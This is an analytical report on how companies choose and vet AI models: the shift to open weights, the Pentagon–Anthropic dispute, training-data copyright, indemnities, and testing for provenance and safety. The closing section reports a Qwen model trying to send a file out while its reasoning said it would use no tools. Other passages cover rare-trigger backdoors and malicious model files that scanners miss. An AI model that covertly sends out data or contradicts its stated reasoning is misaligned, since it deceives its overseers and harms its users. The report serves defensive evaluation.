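By June 2026, Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, was losing money on its models. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50%, meaning that the direct costs of providing the service were $1.50 for every dollar of revenue. The margin became positive again after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.

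Harvey reportedly wanted control as well. In *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, a commentary on Chinese models' quiet spread abroad, Wang (王, 2026) writes that Harvey's release notes present cost as the obvious reason and control as the deeper one. Wang adds that Harvey could see OpenAI and Anthropic moving into legal work, even though OpenAI is one of its investors. This is Wang's reading, but Harvey does have a reason to want control, because a supplier that starts selling to lawyers would be setting its own competitor's costs. Further training also gave Harvey a model better suited to its customers, raising the share of legal tasks it completed in full from 10.8% to 19.7%. Harvey may well still send some work to closed models.

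Wang describes a similar case at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. In late August it reportedly spent $40 million on its own model. Its announcement mentioned only a strong open-source foundation, but its technology chief named Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as the base when an interviewer asked. He compared using someone else's model to renting a house, which is comfortable but never gives the tenant an asset, and training one's own to buying. Wang published the article on a platform where users post their own work, so the details about Thomson Reuters need confirming with the company. The Harvey case is better supported because The Next Web's reporting backs up both the move and the financial motive.

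| Reason for moving | Harvey | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of closed models | Strong evidence | Not a stated reason in Wang's account |
| Owning the model | Reported, as control | Reported, in the comparison with renting |
| Supplier as future competitor | Wang's inference | Wang's inference, from suppliers' general behaviour |
| Fear that the closed model was unsafe | No sign of it | No sign of it |

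Harvey and Thomson Reuters gained the ability to keep and alter a model, but they still couldn't check much of how it was trained. Concern about hidden training data doesn't explain these moves well, because a lawyer using Harvey's new product can't inspect Kimi's training data any more than GPT's.

Sellers of open models encourage customers to think about their dependence on closed suppliers. *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned companies that closed suppliers keep their data and compete with them. The warning about competition fits Harvey's situation, but Mensch was offering his own company as the solution. Cheaper models also attract builders who aren't worried about dependence. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August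 on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. The average price per token fell by 23.2%. Builders who reach an open-weight model through such a service still don't hold the weights, so much of this traffic probably reflects price more than a wish for independence.

### The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic

The Pentagon is the clearest example of a buyer rejecting a supplier because the supplier keeps control over its model. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes Anthropic's position more narrowly. The company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude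 for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If a commander depends on a model and the supplier objects to an operation, the supplier might restrict the model at a critical moment. The army would have to plan for that possibility even if it never happened.

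But every supplier of a closed model has this ability, so the argument, applied strictly, would also rule out OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed in that it had said in advance which uses it would oppose. The government can reasonably reply that a supplier with declared objections is more likely to use its control than one without any. That also means Anthropic was punished for stating its limits openly, while a supplier that kept similar reservations to itself would have escaped the designation.

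The courts have disagreed about which of these descriptions matters more. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about influence over the models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). Both decisions could survive because they concern different laws, but together they leave other suppliers unsure what conditions they can set on government work.

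It is consistent for the government to want a supplier to be able to withdraw a model from others but not from the government itself, and most large customers would probably like the same arrangement. The June export order could stop people using Fable 5 within hours only because Anthropic had kept control of the model. The Pentagon treated the same kind of control as a danger when Anthropic might use it against the government's wishes.

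### Pinning, notice and second suppliers

Builders have several ways to prepare for changes and withdrawals, and each works against only some of them.

| Event | Pinning a version | Notice period | Second supplier | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Helps if the version stays fixed | No help | Gives a basis for comparison | Prevents it |
| Retirement | Works until the closing date | Gives time to test a replacement | Helps if already tested | Prevents it |
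| Supplier ends the contract | No help | Gives time to move | Helps | Avoids it |
| Sudden government order | No help | No help | Helps unless the order covers both | Keeps the copy, though the law may restrict its use |
| Refusal to do a task | No help | No help | Helps if its rules differ | Removes the supplier's filters, though trained refusals remain |

Pinning a product to a dated model version takes little effort and is worth doing, since it stops the supplier's routine upgrades from reaching the product before anyone has tested them. It works only if the supplier keeps its promise not to change that version. The pinned version also may not cover the filters around the model, and changing those can alter the product's behaviour as much as new weights would.

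Notice periods worked roughly as intended for Cursor, but they could not have helped in June, when Anthropic itself had no warning. Gartner observes that most corporate contracts made no provision for a government suspending a model, and advises customers to check the availability terms in theirs. A better contract might entitle a customer to a refund or an early exit, but it can't oblige a supplier to break an export order.

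A second supplier is the most useful protection for a company that wants to stay with closed models, but it takes more work than it sounds. Pan and colleagues found that instructions written for one model may fail even on its successor, and a rival's model may differ still more. Gartner therefore advises companies to decide in advance which tasks may move to which model, instead of accepting the supplier's automatic replacement. It also advises them to pause any task that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour, and in some cases to hand the work back to people. An insurer could let a weaker model sort incoming letters but have staff take over decisions on claims.

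Two American suppliers also answer to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners while Fable 5 was offline. A company that had arranged to switch from Claude to the newest GPT might have been unable to use either. Keeping an open-weight model in reserve avoids that problem, and the loss in quality is smaller than it once was. In September 2026 Mozilla put open models about four months behind closed ones, and judged that either kind could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The gap would be more noticeable on harder tasks. For something like a customer-support assistant, a reserve model that is four months behind is probably good enough, provided the builder has tested it in advance.

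## Copyright in training data: licensed models, indemnities and insurance

A reserve model protects a product against the loss of a supplier, but not against a photographer's or publisher's claim that the product copies their work. Film studios, streaming services and game shops worry about such claims more than most buyers because they sell finished works and usually have to promise that they hold the rights. They are the clearest examples of buyers refusing AI material because of a model's training data, though the strictest of their documented rules lasted less than a year.

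### Steam's rule on training data

In June 2023 Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, refused to sell *Dreamio: AI-Powered Adventures*. Its developer, Oleg Skutte, had used the image generator Stable Diffusion for the illustrations and ChatGPT for the story. According to Game World Observer, Valve told him it was unclear whether the AI behind these assets had "sufficient rights to the training data". Skutte complained that Steam was still selling another game that did exactly the same.

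An anonymous developer described an even stricter demand in PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam*. Valve would accept the game's AI-generated art only if the developer could confirm that they "own the rights to all of the IP used in the data set". The developer retouched the art by hand and tried again, but Valve refused in the same words it used to Skutte. Valve neither confirmed nor denied this account, but the matching words make it believable. The condition effectively banned art made with Stable Diffusion, since nobody using that model could have met it.

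Valve dropped the condition in January 2024. Under the new policy, described in PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*, developers declare their use of AI and promise that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing. If the AI creates content during play, they must also describe the safeguards around it. Valve's *Content Survey*, the form developers fill in, has no question about training data, and Valve's reviewers check AI output the same way as any other content. In January 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, Valve clarified that the form is not aimed at tools that only make developers more efficient, such as coding assistants.

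Many developers have since declared AI use. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* cites an analysis that found nearly 8,000 games that declared AI use among releases in the first half of 2025, compared with about 1,000 in all of 2024. The 2025 figure looks too high and may include older games, since only about 14,000 games came out on Steam in all of 2023.

Valve said in 2023 that its reviews reflected copyright law and not its own opinion of AI. If its aim was to avoid liability, a developer's promise protects it nearly as well as knowing what was in the training data, and is much easier to get.

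### What Netflix and the film studios require

Netflix published guidance for its production partners in 2025, and TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes much of it. A partner that follows five principles may only need to tell Netflix about its plans. The principles include not recreating identifiable features of copyrighted work, not using tools that train on production data, and keeping the generated material temporary. AI material in the finished programme needs written approval. Netflix also forbids partners to train or fine-tune a model on an artist's work without legal clearance.

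None of the five principles covers the data that the tool's developer used to train it, so a partner could follow all five while using a model trained on pictures scraped from the web.

Film studios appear to be more cautious. The entertainment-data company Luminate's *Why Gen AI in Content Production Poses Legal Risks to Studios* (2025) reports that even studios hopeful about AI restrict it in most production work. The main exceptions are temporary material for planning and tools that modify existing footage, for example to make an actor look younger. Studios' advisers examine training data, among other things. Luminate doesn't name the studios or quote their rules, so it is hard to tell how often a studio rejects a model for its data alone.

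Content companies' contracts also typically forbid performers and vendors to use AI tools without advance approval from the legal department, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI in Content Creation* (2026), the law firm's summary of a meeting it hosted in April.

Those lawyers also have reason for caution because the US Copyright Office takes the position that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the result. A studio might therefore be unable to stop others from copying an AI-generated character, even if the model's developer had licensed every picture in the training data. Some refusals that look like objections to training data are probably about owning the output. This would also explain why people at the meeting were more comfortable with AI material in the background than in a central role.

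| Rule | What the developer or partner must provide | Does it cover the model's original training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, 2023 | Confirmation of rights to everything in the data | Yes |
| Steam, since 2024 | A promise not to infringe, and safeguards for content made during play | No |
| Netflix, 2025 | Output that doesn't copy protected work, clearance for fine-tuning data, approval for finished material | Not in its five principles |
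| Typical vendor contracts, 2026 | Approval from the legal department | Up to the lawyers |

### Models trained on licensed or public-domain data

Some suppliers respond by training only on material they say they have the right to use. Luminate lists Adobe, Getty Images, Shutterstock, Moonvalley and Bria among the companies that have built such models.

A legal language-model project has done something similar for text. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, collected more than 132 million documents from 16 sources. To be included, a source had to pass one of three tests, which they applied in order:

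1. The text never had copyright protection, as with American statutes and court decisions.
2. The text has since entered the public domain.
3. The text is still protected, but its licence allows commercial use and training on terms that a developer can realistically meet.

The team therefore used the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* instead of a recent one. They left out Wikipedia because its licence requires users to credit the authors and share any adaptation on the same terms. When they asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, how a developer could comply, it said a general notice to customers would not be enough.

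Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They accepted Wikipedia's licence as open and included the site's text in a collection of about eight terabytes. Two careful teams with similar aims disagree about such a familiar source, so a buyer who hears that a model's data is "openly licensed" still needs to know whose definition the supplier used.

The licence labels on the data can also be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone reposts a protected work under a free licence without the right to do so. A dataset may also carry an open licence that covers the collection but not the individual documents in it. Bommarito and colleagues say they found a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted text in a quick look at Common Corpus, a rival dataset whose makers described it as free of such problems. Kandpal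 and colleagues admit that some unsuitable material may have slipped into their own collection.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on openly licensed text to test whether such text is good enough for training. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets. This is good evidence that the approach works, but both Llamas date from 2023, and a builder choosing today would compare Kandpal's models with Qwen 3 or Kimi.

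Harvey built its legal software on Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters reportedly built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Neither company seems to have accepted a weaker model to avoid unlicensed training data, even though legal software should be the easiest market for models trained on licensed data.

A licensed model may not solve a film studio's rights problem either. A photographer can license pictures for training without agreeing to let a studio sell a film containing images derived from them. Luminate notes that model licences rarely disclose which uses the contributors allowed. A studio that trains a model on its own films has the same problem, because its actors agreed to appear in those films, not in the model's output. Scott Mann, who runs the film-AI company Flawless, compares this to putting uncleared music in a television programme. Flawless has an interest in stressing consent, but a producer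 who has to guarantee the rights to a distributor would probably agree with him.

Meeka Bondy, a lawyer quoted in Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*, says that the copyright risk "goes way down" when a studio further trains a model on its own work, because the studio adds only things it has rights to. Some risk remains because the output still depends on the base model and its data.

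### Testing claims about where data came from

Adobe's image generator, Firefly, shows how much a claim about licensed data can leave out. Adobe said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its licensed image library, and sold it as a "commercially safe" alternative to rivals such as Midjourney, which was trained on pictures scraped from the web. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* revealed that the training set also contained pictures generated by those rivals' systems. Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* reports that people had submitted AI-generated pictures to Adobe Stock and that Adobe paid them bonuses for contributing to the training. Adobe replied that such pictures made up only 5% of the training images.

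Even if Adobe had a valid licence from every one of these contributors, a licence from someone who typed a prompt into Midjourney doesn't include permission from the artists whose work Midjourney's maker had scraped.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) reports the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's view that the AI images in its training data probably did not make Firefly less safe commercially, but undermined the idea that it was different from its competitors. If she is right, the images gave customers who only wanted to avoid lawsuits little reason to leave, but gave those who objected to the use of scraped art a much better reason to feel misled.

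Adobe has since released more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a form that EU law requires. It covers Firefly Image Model 5, which was trained on more than a billion images. The listed sources are an open dataset, commercially licensed material, public-domain pictures from sites such as Flickr, images generated by Adobe's own models, and unnamed private datasets from other third parties. The form's question about synthetic data covers data that the developer made or commissioned. A Midjourney picture uploaded by a contributor could fall outside that question and count as an ordinary licensed image, so a buyer couldn't tell even from a truthful answer whether the practice of 2024 has stopped.

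A buyer might prefer certification by an outside body. The nonprofit Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be in the public domain, openly licensed, owned by the developer, or supplied for training under a contract with someone who has the right to license it. Any outside model used in the product, or used to generate synthetic data for it, must meet the same standard. On a strict reading, this would have ruled out the Midjourney pictures in Firefly's training set. Fairly Trained certified its first language model in March 2024, according to Mealey's *Accrediting Group Certifies 1st Large Language Model Trained On ‘Clean’ Data*.

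Fairly Trained reviews a developer's written submission, sometimes asks for more information, and reassesses the certificate every year. Even the largest companies pay only $500 for the submission and $6,000 a year. Those fees could not cover checking the origin of a billion pictures, so the certificate is mainly evidence that the developer has described an acceptable process and could be exposed if the description proves false.

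Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* says that the organization accepts consent from a record label or stock library without separate consent from each artist, and that it expects companies to report changes in their own practices. It can also withdraw a certificate if it learns of a problem some other way. A certificate may cover only part of a product, as with the music company Jen, which had its audio models certified. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* requires such companies to tell users which parts are not certified.

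### An indemnity, clause by clause

Other suppliers keep their training data secret and promise to pay if a customer gets sued. Loeb & Loeb warn that standard online terms for AI tools often require the customer to indemnify the supplier instead. The largest developers' business terms are more favorable to customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include an indemnity that expressly covers claims about training data.

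| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| K.1, cover | Anthropic defends the customer against intellectual property claims over paid use or outputs, and pays court judgments and settlements it approves | Claims about free use, or use that breaks the terms |
| K.3, exclusions | Most exclusions apply only to the extent that they caused the claim | Claims arising from the customer's changes, its own data, other companies' technology, patented inventions in an output, trademark use, or copying it should have noticed |
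| K.4, defence | Anthropic chooses the lawyers and the strategy | Control of the case, though it can refuse a settlement that admits fault or imposes lasting duties |
| K.5, sole remedy | Payment under the indemnity | Any other remedy under the contract for the same claim |
| L.2, warranties | None that the service or its outputs are accurate or free of infringement | The risk of errors |
| L.3, limits | No cap on the indemnity | For most other losses, no more than a year's fees, and nothing for lost profits |

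The exclusions matter a lot to builders, who nearly always connect Claude to other software and edit some of its output. For example, a game studio might ask Claude for a song, change two lines and put it in a game. If the lines Claude wrote copy a real song, the studio has a good argument that its edits didn't cause the copyright claim. If the studio had pasted the real song into the prompt and asked for something similar, it would probably not be covered.

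Under clause K.2, the customer must also defend Anthropic against claims about the customer's own data or prohibited uses, and the customer's liability, like Anthropic's, is uncapped. A small company that uploads other people's documents could owe more than it would ever pay in fees.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, offer similar cover for outputs. The indemnity doesn't apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with another company's products, an exclusion that is broader than Anthropic's because it lacks the "to the extent" wording. Customers can also lose cover by switching off OpenAI's filters or ignoring its citations. OpenAI doesn't cover test versions or a tool that creates voices from written descriptions.

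Neither promise guarantees that the service will continue. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, let the company end the contract and refund prepaid fees if it could not practically license or replace an infringing service. Anthropic can suspend access if providing the service becomes unlawful or much more expensive, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses from the interruption.

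An indemnity can make the facts about training data less valuable to a buyer. If *p* is the chance of a claim, *L* its cost and *c* the share that the supplier pays, the buyer's expected loss is:

p × L × (1 − c)

The more of a copyright claim an indemnity covers, the less financial reason a buyer has to ask about the training data, and a buyer with full cover would have none. Suppose, hypothetically, that a claim costs $2 million and the buyer learns that the developer used pirated books, which raises the chance of a claim from 1% to 5%. Without an indemnity, the buyer's expected loss rises from $20,000 to $100,000, which is enough to be worth acting on. If the supplier pays 90% of the claim, the expected loss rises only from $2,000 to $10,000.

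It makes sense for Anthropic to indemnify customers against copyright claims, because Anthropic knows what it trained on and the customers don't. But an indemnity is poor evidence that the training data was free of copyright problems, because a rich supplier can budget for claims.

### What the rulings changed for buyers

In June 2025, a federal judge in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, an American defence for some uses of protected work without permission, but that the defence did not cover a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, largely because the writers who sued had brought too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books.

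These results made American courts less likely to treat every model trained on copyrighted books as unlawful, but they are far from a general permission. In February 2025, Thomson Reuters had won an early ruling against Ross Intelligence, which used Westlaw material to build a competing legal research tool. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026) reports continuing American lawsuits over scraping, alongside growth in licensing.

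All of these cases were against AI developers, and the Anthropic settlement shows that a developer can absorb a very large claim without its customers paying anything. But the settlement concerned Anthropic's past copying and gave customers no licence for what Claude writes. An author who finds a passage from their novel in a customer's product could still sue the customer. The customer would then need the indemnity, which is worth more from a company with Anthropic's revenue than from a small start-up, even one that licensed all its data.

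European courts have disagreed on whether a model's weights can count as a copy of works in its training data, which matters to anyone who downloads a model. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they could reproduce, and held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who had typed the prompts. The Munich ruling is reassuring for customers of closed models, but by the same reasoning a German company that keeps open weights on its own server might be storing copies of the lyrics itself, and it would probably have no supplier to pay the claim.

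### How insurers are limiting AI cover

Insurance could cover what an indemnity leaves out, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions in January 2026 after insurers asked for ways to manage the risk, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The last category normally includes copyright claims over a company's advertisements. If the furniture shop used an AI-generated picture in an advertisement and a photographer sued, a policy with this exclusion would probably not pay.

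Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Carrier Management (2026), has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the new wording. Some insurers have gone further with "absolute" exclusions, which Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes as removing all cover if a claim involves the use or development of AI. Fenwick warns that new definitions or questions on application forms can also reduce cover, less visibly. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that other policies might still pay for some losses, such as cyber insurance for a privacy claim or property insurance for a shutdown after an AI failure.

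Most of these accounts come from law firms that sell advice on such disputes, and an insurer that files for permission to use an exclusion may not put it in many policies. There is much less evidence about what insurers charge when they cover AI. If insurers could judge the risk in a model's training data, they might charge less to cover a licensed model, which would give buyers a financial reason to ask about the data again. Excluding all generative AI gives buyers no such reason, because a company using Firefly loses the same cover as one using Midjourney.

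Buyers ask about copyright, and vendors make promises about it, more than about most other things a builder can't see in a model, probably because a rights holder can demand money from the buyer. A studio asks about training data because it has to guarantee its film to a distributor, and a software company accepts an indemnity because it fears being sued. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. If a customer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the terms make the customer responsible for having checked the advice. The illustrators whose pictures went into a model are not party to any of these contracts, and a buyer with a good indemnity has little commercial reason to ask about them.

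## Testing and retraining a model instead of rejecting it

A builder who worries that a model file contains malicious code, or that a chatbot will do something dangerous once in a hundred thousand conversations, can reject the model or test it and retrain it to fix what is wrong. A copyright indemnity won't help with these faults. Most of the tests cost little to run, and some work very well. But each checks for only a narrow range of faults, and even running them all can't rule out a backdoor.

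| Check | Access it needs | What it can find | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scan | The downloaded file | Code that runs when the file loads | Misses disguised code and flags harmless files |
| Signature | The file and the publisher's signature | Changes made after signing | Doesn't cover copies that others have converted |
| AI bill of materials | The supplier's records | Declared ancestors, data and licences | Gaps and false entries |
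| Lineage test | Usually the weights of both models | Weights that share an ancestor | Radical rebuilding, distillation |
| Behavioural test | A model the builder can run or query | Common failures on inputs like the tests | Rare failures and untested triggers |
| Substitution audit | The service and a trusted copy of the claimed model | A service running a different model | Similar substitutes, and honest changes that look like fraud |

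### Scanning and signing files

Just loading a model file can be dangerous. The older "pickle" format stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add instructions that steal data or delete files as soon as someone loads the file. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF prevent this by storing only data.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), so most builders can avoid the format. But OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all publish pickle files, and the most popular one gets 7.2 million downloads a month.

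A scanner looks for suspicious instructions in a file before it loads. Hugging Face uses a scanner called PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in the same study. An engineer who gets warnings for a quarter of harmless files will probably start ignoring the warnings.

Scanners also miss some attacks. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compared several on 84 files labelled malicious. PickleScan missed five and ModelScan missed nine, although one file that both missed turned out to contain no attack. The paper's own tool, ModelShield, runs each file and monitors its behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84, some of them because the attack needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Qin and colleagues' scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark with a false alarm rate of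 0.7%, but they built the benchmark themselves. Attackers will also adapt to any scanner that becomes popular. Choosing a Safetensors file is simpler where the publisher offers one.

A signature links a file's hash to its publisher, so a builder can tell whether someone has altered the file since the publisher signed it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) set out in June 2025. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

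Many people run a quantized copy of a model, often made by a stranger, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The stranger can sign the copy too, but that proves only who made it. To check that the copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models and found that none recorded enough detail to repeat the conversion exactly.

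The problem looks fixable, since the source material was available for 148 of the 198. After supplying two settings that the model cards left out, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight files from four Qwen repositories. If publishers recorded those settings, other people could check their work. Without an exact match, a checker has to guess whether small differences come from tampering, and Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could slightly alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without the changes standing out. Even an exact match wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the original.

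### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is useful for the ordinary software around a model. Hu and colleagues traced how flaws spread between packages and found that a critical flaw reaches an average of 142 other packages at the second level of dependency and 238 at the third. A company with a complete list of its packages and versions can search for the faulty one in minutes.

The part about the model is harder to fill in. Ajibode and colleagues report that these lists are not yet widely used, and they cite research that found them hard to produce or audit because the necessary data is missing.

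A list that looks complete may also be wrong. If Cursor had supplied one for Composer 2 at launch and left out Kimi, nothing would have looked missing. Adobe could truthfully have recorded a contributor's Midjourney image as licensed. Writing the list into the contract gives a builder some recourse against false entries but doesn't help the builder detect them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

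A builder can check some claims about ancestry without the supplier's help. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units inside a neural network have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, rearranges the weights in the file but leaves the model's answers unchanged. The 17th unit in one model therefore has no special relation to the 17th unit in a separately trained model. But when one model descends from the other, their units still line up, because further training usually changes them only gradually.

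The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, then makes *T* shuffled copies of the first model and measures each of those against the second. Suppose *k* of the copies are at least as similar to the second model as the unshuffled original is. In its standard form, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

With 999 copies and *k* = 0, p is 0.001, so independently trained models would match this well at most once in a thousand comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also devised measures that reach much smaller p-values without needing so many copies. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama 2's design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French developer Mistral, came from Llama 2.

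Anyone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units before release. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches up corresponding units. It still works after shuffling, and even after individual layers are retrained from scratch, but its p-values are no longer exact. Both tests treat a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights, so a model trained only on Claude's answers would pass as unrelated to Claude.

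At the end of April 2026, Cisco released a free tool based on similar ideas, the Model Provenance Kit. The tool first compares the designs of two models and, if the result is inconclusive, measures the similarity of their weights in five ways. It can also search for a model's likely relatives in a database, which covered about 150 base models at launch, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). In Cisco's test on 111 pairs, the tool got four wrong, all involving drastic changes such as reducing a 12-layer model to four layers or replacing its whole vocabulary. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports a perfect score for another method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. That method takes under 30 seconds on a single graphics card.

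A builder who can download both models can usually find out whether their weights are related. Cisco mentions Composer 2 as an example of why this matters, but Cursor's customers could not have used the tool on it, because they reach the model only through Cursor's service. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only text from the suspect model and word-by-word probabilities from the supposed ancestor. The test assumes that nobody has set up the suspect model to detect the test questions or alter its answers to them, but a company concealing a model's origin is the most likely to do so.

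### Qwen's descendants at NVIDIA

In August 2026, Cisco and the company VAIL applied their methods to models from NVIDIA. NVIDIA is American, but according to its documentation, some of its Nemotron models started from Qwen, others from Llama and others from NVIDIA's own weights. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether those origins were still detectable.

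For each Nemotron model, Cisco took the 15 models with the most similar weights from its catalogue of 184 and counted how many were Qwen models. VAIL did the same with the 100 models from its catalogue of 1,159 whose behaviour was most similar, measured by the probabilities they gave to possible next words.

| What the Nemotron models started from | Qwen's share of closest models, by weights | Qwen's share of closest models, by behaviour |
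|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups' averages in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents, but individual models varied a lot. Measured by behaviour, Qwen's share ranged from 0% to 54% for the models that started from Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those with NVIDIA's own weights. The share is therefore a poor way to classify a single model, and comparing the model directly with its suspected parent would be better.

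The middle group is the most interesting because its behaviour resembles Qwen's, although its weights look no closer to Qwen's than chance would predict. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training text, which might explain the resemblance, but Chang and colleagues can't rule out chance or differences between the two catalogues.

A company that bans Chinese models and picks NVIDIA's Nemotron may still be running a descendant of Qwen, though NVIDIA has been open about the connection. This matters little if the ban is about where data goes, but choosing a model with NVIDIA's name on it doesn't protect the company from a fault hidden in Qwen's weights.

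### How much a clean test proves

Lineage tests can't show what a model will do, so builders also need to test its behaviour. They give the model a set of inputs, or hire someone to attack it, and count the bad answers. This works with both open and closed models, and is very good at finding frequent faults but much worse at finding rare ones.

Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of inputs. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

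(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to a service with 80,000 conversations a day, about as many as Airbnb's Qwen chatbot handles.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 800 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 24 |
| 240,000 | 0.00125% | 1 |

The real rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 10,000 clean tests can't rule out 24 failures a day. Twenty-four wrong refunds are much less serious than 24 pieces of dangerous medical advice. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.047%, or 38 failures a day.

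The formula also assumes that whoever grades the answers notices every failure. If graders catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles. The tests must also be independent, so ten thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions may amount to little more than a hundred tests.

Even the correct bound applies only to inputs like those in the tests. A backdoor might be triggered by a phrase that appears in one ordinary conversation in a million. Ten thousand realistic tests would have about a 1% chance of including the phrase. The builder's bound would still be correct for ordinary conversations, because the average failure rate would be well below it. But an attacker who knows the phrase could put it in every message and make the model fail every time. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the tester has to think of the phrase. CrowdStrike's researchers had to think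 of mentioning places like Tibet in their requests to discover that these mentions could make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code.

In October 2026, Cohere found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest models, had tried to send a file to a storage address in Beijing. Cohere had put the model in an isolated environment and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that the model tried to send the file just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The isolated environment blocked the connection. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, reports that Cohere saw this behaviour less than once per 100,000 calls. When the researchers repeated the prompt, the model simply wrote the rule. At the reported rate, a builder running 10,000 tests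 would miss the behaviour at least nine times out of ten.

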